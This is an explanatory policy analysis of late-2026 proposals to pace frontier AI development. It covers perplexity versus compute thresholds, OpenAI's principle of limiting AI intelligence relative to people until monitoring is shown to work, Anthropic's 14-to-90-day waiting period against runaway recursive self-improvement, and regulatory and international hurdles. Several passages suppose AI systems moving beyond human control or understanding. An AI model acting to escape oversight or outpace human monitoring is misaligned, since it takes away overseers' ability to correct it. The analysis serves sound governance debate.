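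A limit on compute has practical advantages over a limit on loss. A government can find large data centres and ask what they are being used for, and a developer can say before training begins how many FLOP it will use. Loss becomes known only as training proceeds, and only to people with access to the model. A fixed loss limit also takes less compute to reach as algorithms improve. If a run needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach it now and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same result will need only about 5.6 × 10²⁵ in two years, which many more companies can afford. An agreement among today's leading developers would then not cover some of the companies able to exceed the limit.

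In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules based on a model's characteristics, such as training compute, may quickly go out of date. They would instead regulate large AI developers as companies. A limit based on perplexity avoids the problem that better algorithms need less compute, but perplexity is still a characteristic of one model, and they note that capabilities increasingly come from the software around a model and the compute used to run it.

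Perplexity therefore seems better for defining a limit on pretraining, and compute seems better for deciding which developers must be tested. A rule could require any developer that uses more than a set amount of training compute to have an independent evaluator measure its model's perplexity. Lowering that amount over time could let the rule keep up as training becomes more compute-efficient.

### OpenAI's statement of 30 November

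Eight days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI published a more ambitious proposal under the names of Altman, Brockman and the company. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes its two principles:

- Developers should limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and raise the limit as safety techniques become more reliable.
- Developers should pass each successive capability threshold only after showing that sufficient safeguards are in place.

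OpenAI said perplexity, used with other evaluations, was the most promising basis for these thresholds. The conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI also promised to keep publishing its progress on perplexity, but it did not give a number for any limit.

The first principle goes beyond most scaling frameworks, which allow any level of capability if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Better safeguards would not necessarily solve that problem, which is a serious reason for a separate limit. But perplexity is a poor measure of intelligence relative to people. People are not good at assigning exact probabilities to the next token, so the scale has no obvious human baseline.

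Altman called a shared limit a high-level idea whose details would matter a great deal. At present those details include the limit itself, the test and the consequence of crossing it, and a voluntary promise that omits them is easy to keep. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models despite their calls to slow down. OpenAI's commitment to publish its scores is more useful for now, because outsiders will notice if the company stops.

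### A waiting period between generations

On the same day, Amodei proposed limiting how soon a new model may help to build the next one. Anthropic is trying this on a small scale. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may use it for safety and security research during that time once they have confirmed it is safe to run internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it.

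The aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement from running faster than people can follow. If one generation takes T days to develop and the next cannot begin until a wait of w days has passed, the number of generations in a year is

365 / (T + w)

| Time to develop a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
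| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A waiting period has little effect until AI makes development fast, when its effect becomes large. A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however quickly the models work. The 14-day wait in Anthropic's trial would allow as many as 26, so it would barely restrain the runaway growth that worries Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

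The calculation exaggerates the slowdown in one respect, because researchers can continue with the previous model while they wait. It also doesn't account for the size of each step. A company held to four generations a year might make each one a much bigger improvement, and lawyers could dispute whether a modest update "advances the frontier". Regulators would also have to cover snapshots used before training ends, or a developer could use a nearly finished model before the waiting period begins. A perplexity limit would restrict how much each generation could improve, so it would complement a waiting period.

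### Regulators with the power to block a run

Amodei's other legislative principles would require a company to assess risks when it begins to train a frontier model, use it internally or release it, and to disclose major incidents. Government bodies or approved third parties would test models and audit companies, and evaluators inside the companies would have access similar to that of employees. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, or its safeguards did not match its capabilities, the authorities could block its training, internal use or release.

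This is a much larger change than OpenAI's proposal because a regulator could stop a developer that disagreed. It would also solve a legal problem, since competitors that agree among themselves to hold back their products could face antitrust claims. Amodei said in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

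Mowshowitz likes the principles but doubts they would bind a reluctant company. He expects xAI or Meta could write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much, and notes that Anthropic already writes one document for California and another for itself. Mandatory tests have the same weakness unless the law states which results would stop a model. Amodei has not specified those results, so the regulator would have to solve a problem that developers have failed to solve in their own frameworks.

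Other critics worry about the regulator's power. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objects that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also argues that when rules are made for companies with large legal teams, incumbents get to write them and shut out newcomers.

Anthropic had partly anticipated the second complaint. Its June 2026 framework would have covered only developers that trained models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Few start-ups would meet those thresholds. A waiting period might help smaller rivals, because it delays the leading company.

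Entrenchment becomes a danger again when a challenger grows large enough to compete, because the established companies would by then have audited systems, experienced compliance staff and good relations with the agency. OpenAI's monitoring milestone could have a similar effect if only the leading laboratories could afford to meet it, or if they designed it around their own methods. A public monitoring standard that any developer could use would reduce this advantage. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to address, because clear procedures and courts would help against abuse but would not make an agency act if the government opposed slowing down.

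Some politicians consider the proposals far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. A ban would remove the need to agree on successive limits, but legislators would still have to define the point at which it applied and would face the same measurement problems.

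### Who has agreed?

No other large developer had publicly accepted a perplexity limit by 24 November, and it is hard to see how one could, since there is no specific number to accept. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers said a low score does not prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief said different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Both points are correct, but neither shows whether Google DeepMind or Microsoft would join an agreement. Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, according to Mowshowitz, who complains that it has not named a concrete alternative measure.

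The general idea of pacing had more support. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI among those who backed Amodei's September essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was more doubtful. A company gives up very little by supporting pacing in general until someone asks it to stop at a particular point.

Altman has suggested using the White House Accord, under which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI agreed in September to develop safety standards. That would at least bring the main American companies into one discussion, and government involvement might ease the antitrust problem. But the accord is voluntary, and President Trump had already rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown.

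China's developers are outside the accord. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China. Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. If Chinese companies used every delay to catch up, four waits of 90 days would erase even a twelve-month lead. They would probably gain less, because American companies would keep working during each wait, and Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to slow Chinese developers. If a limit lasts until monitoring improves, however long that takes, export controls may not be enough, and the American developers would eventually need China to accept the limit too.
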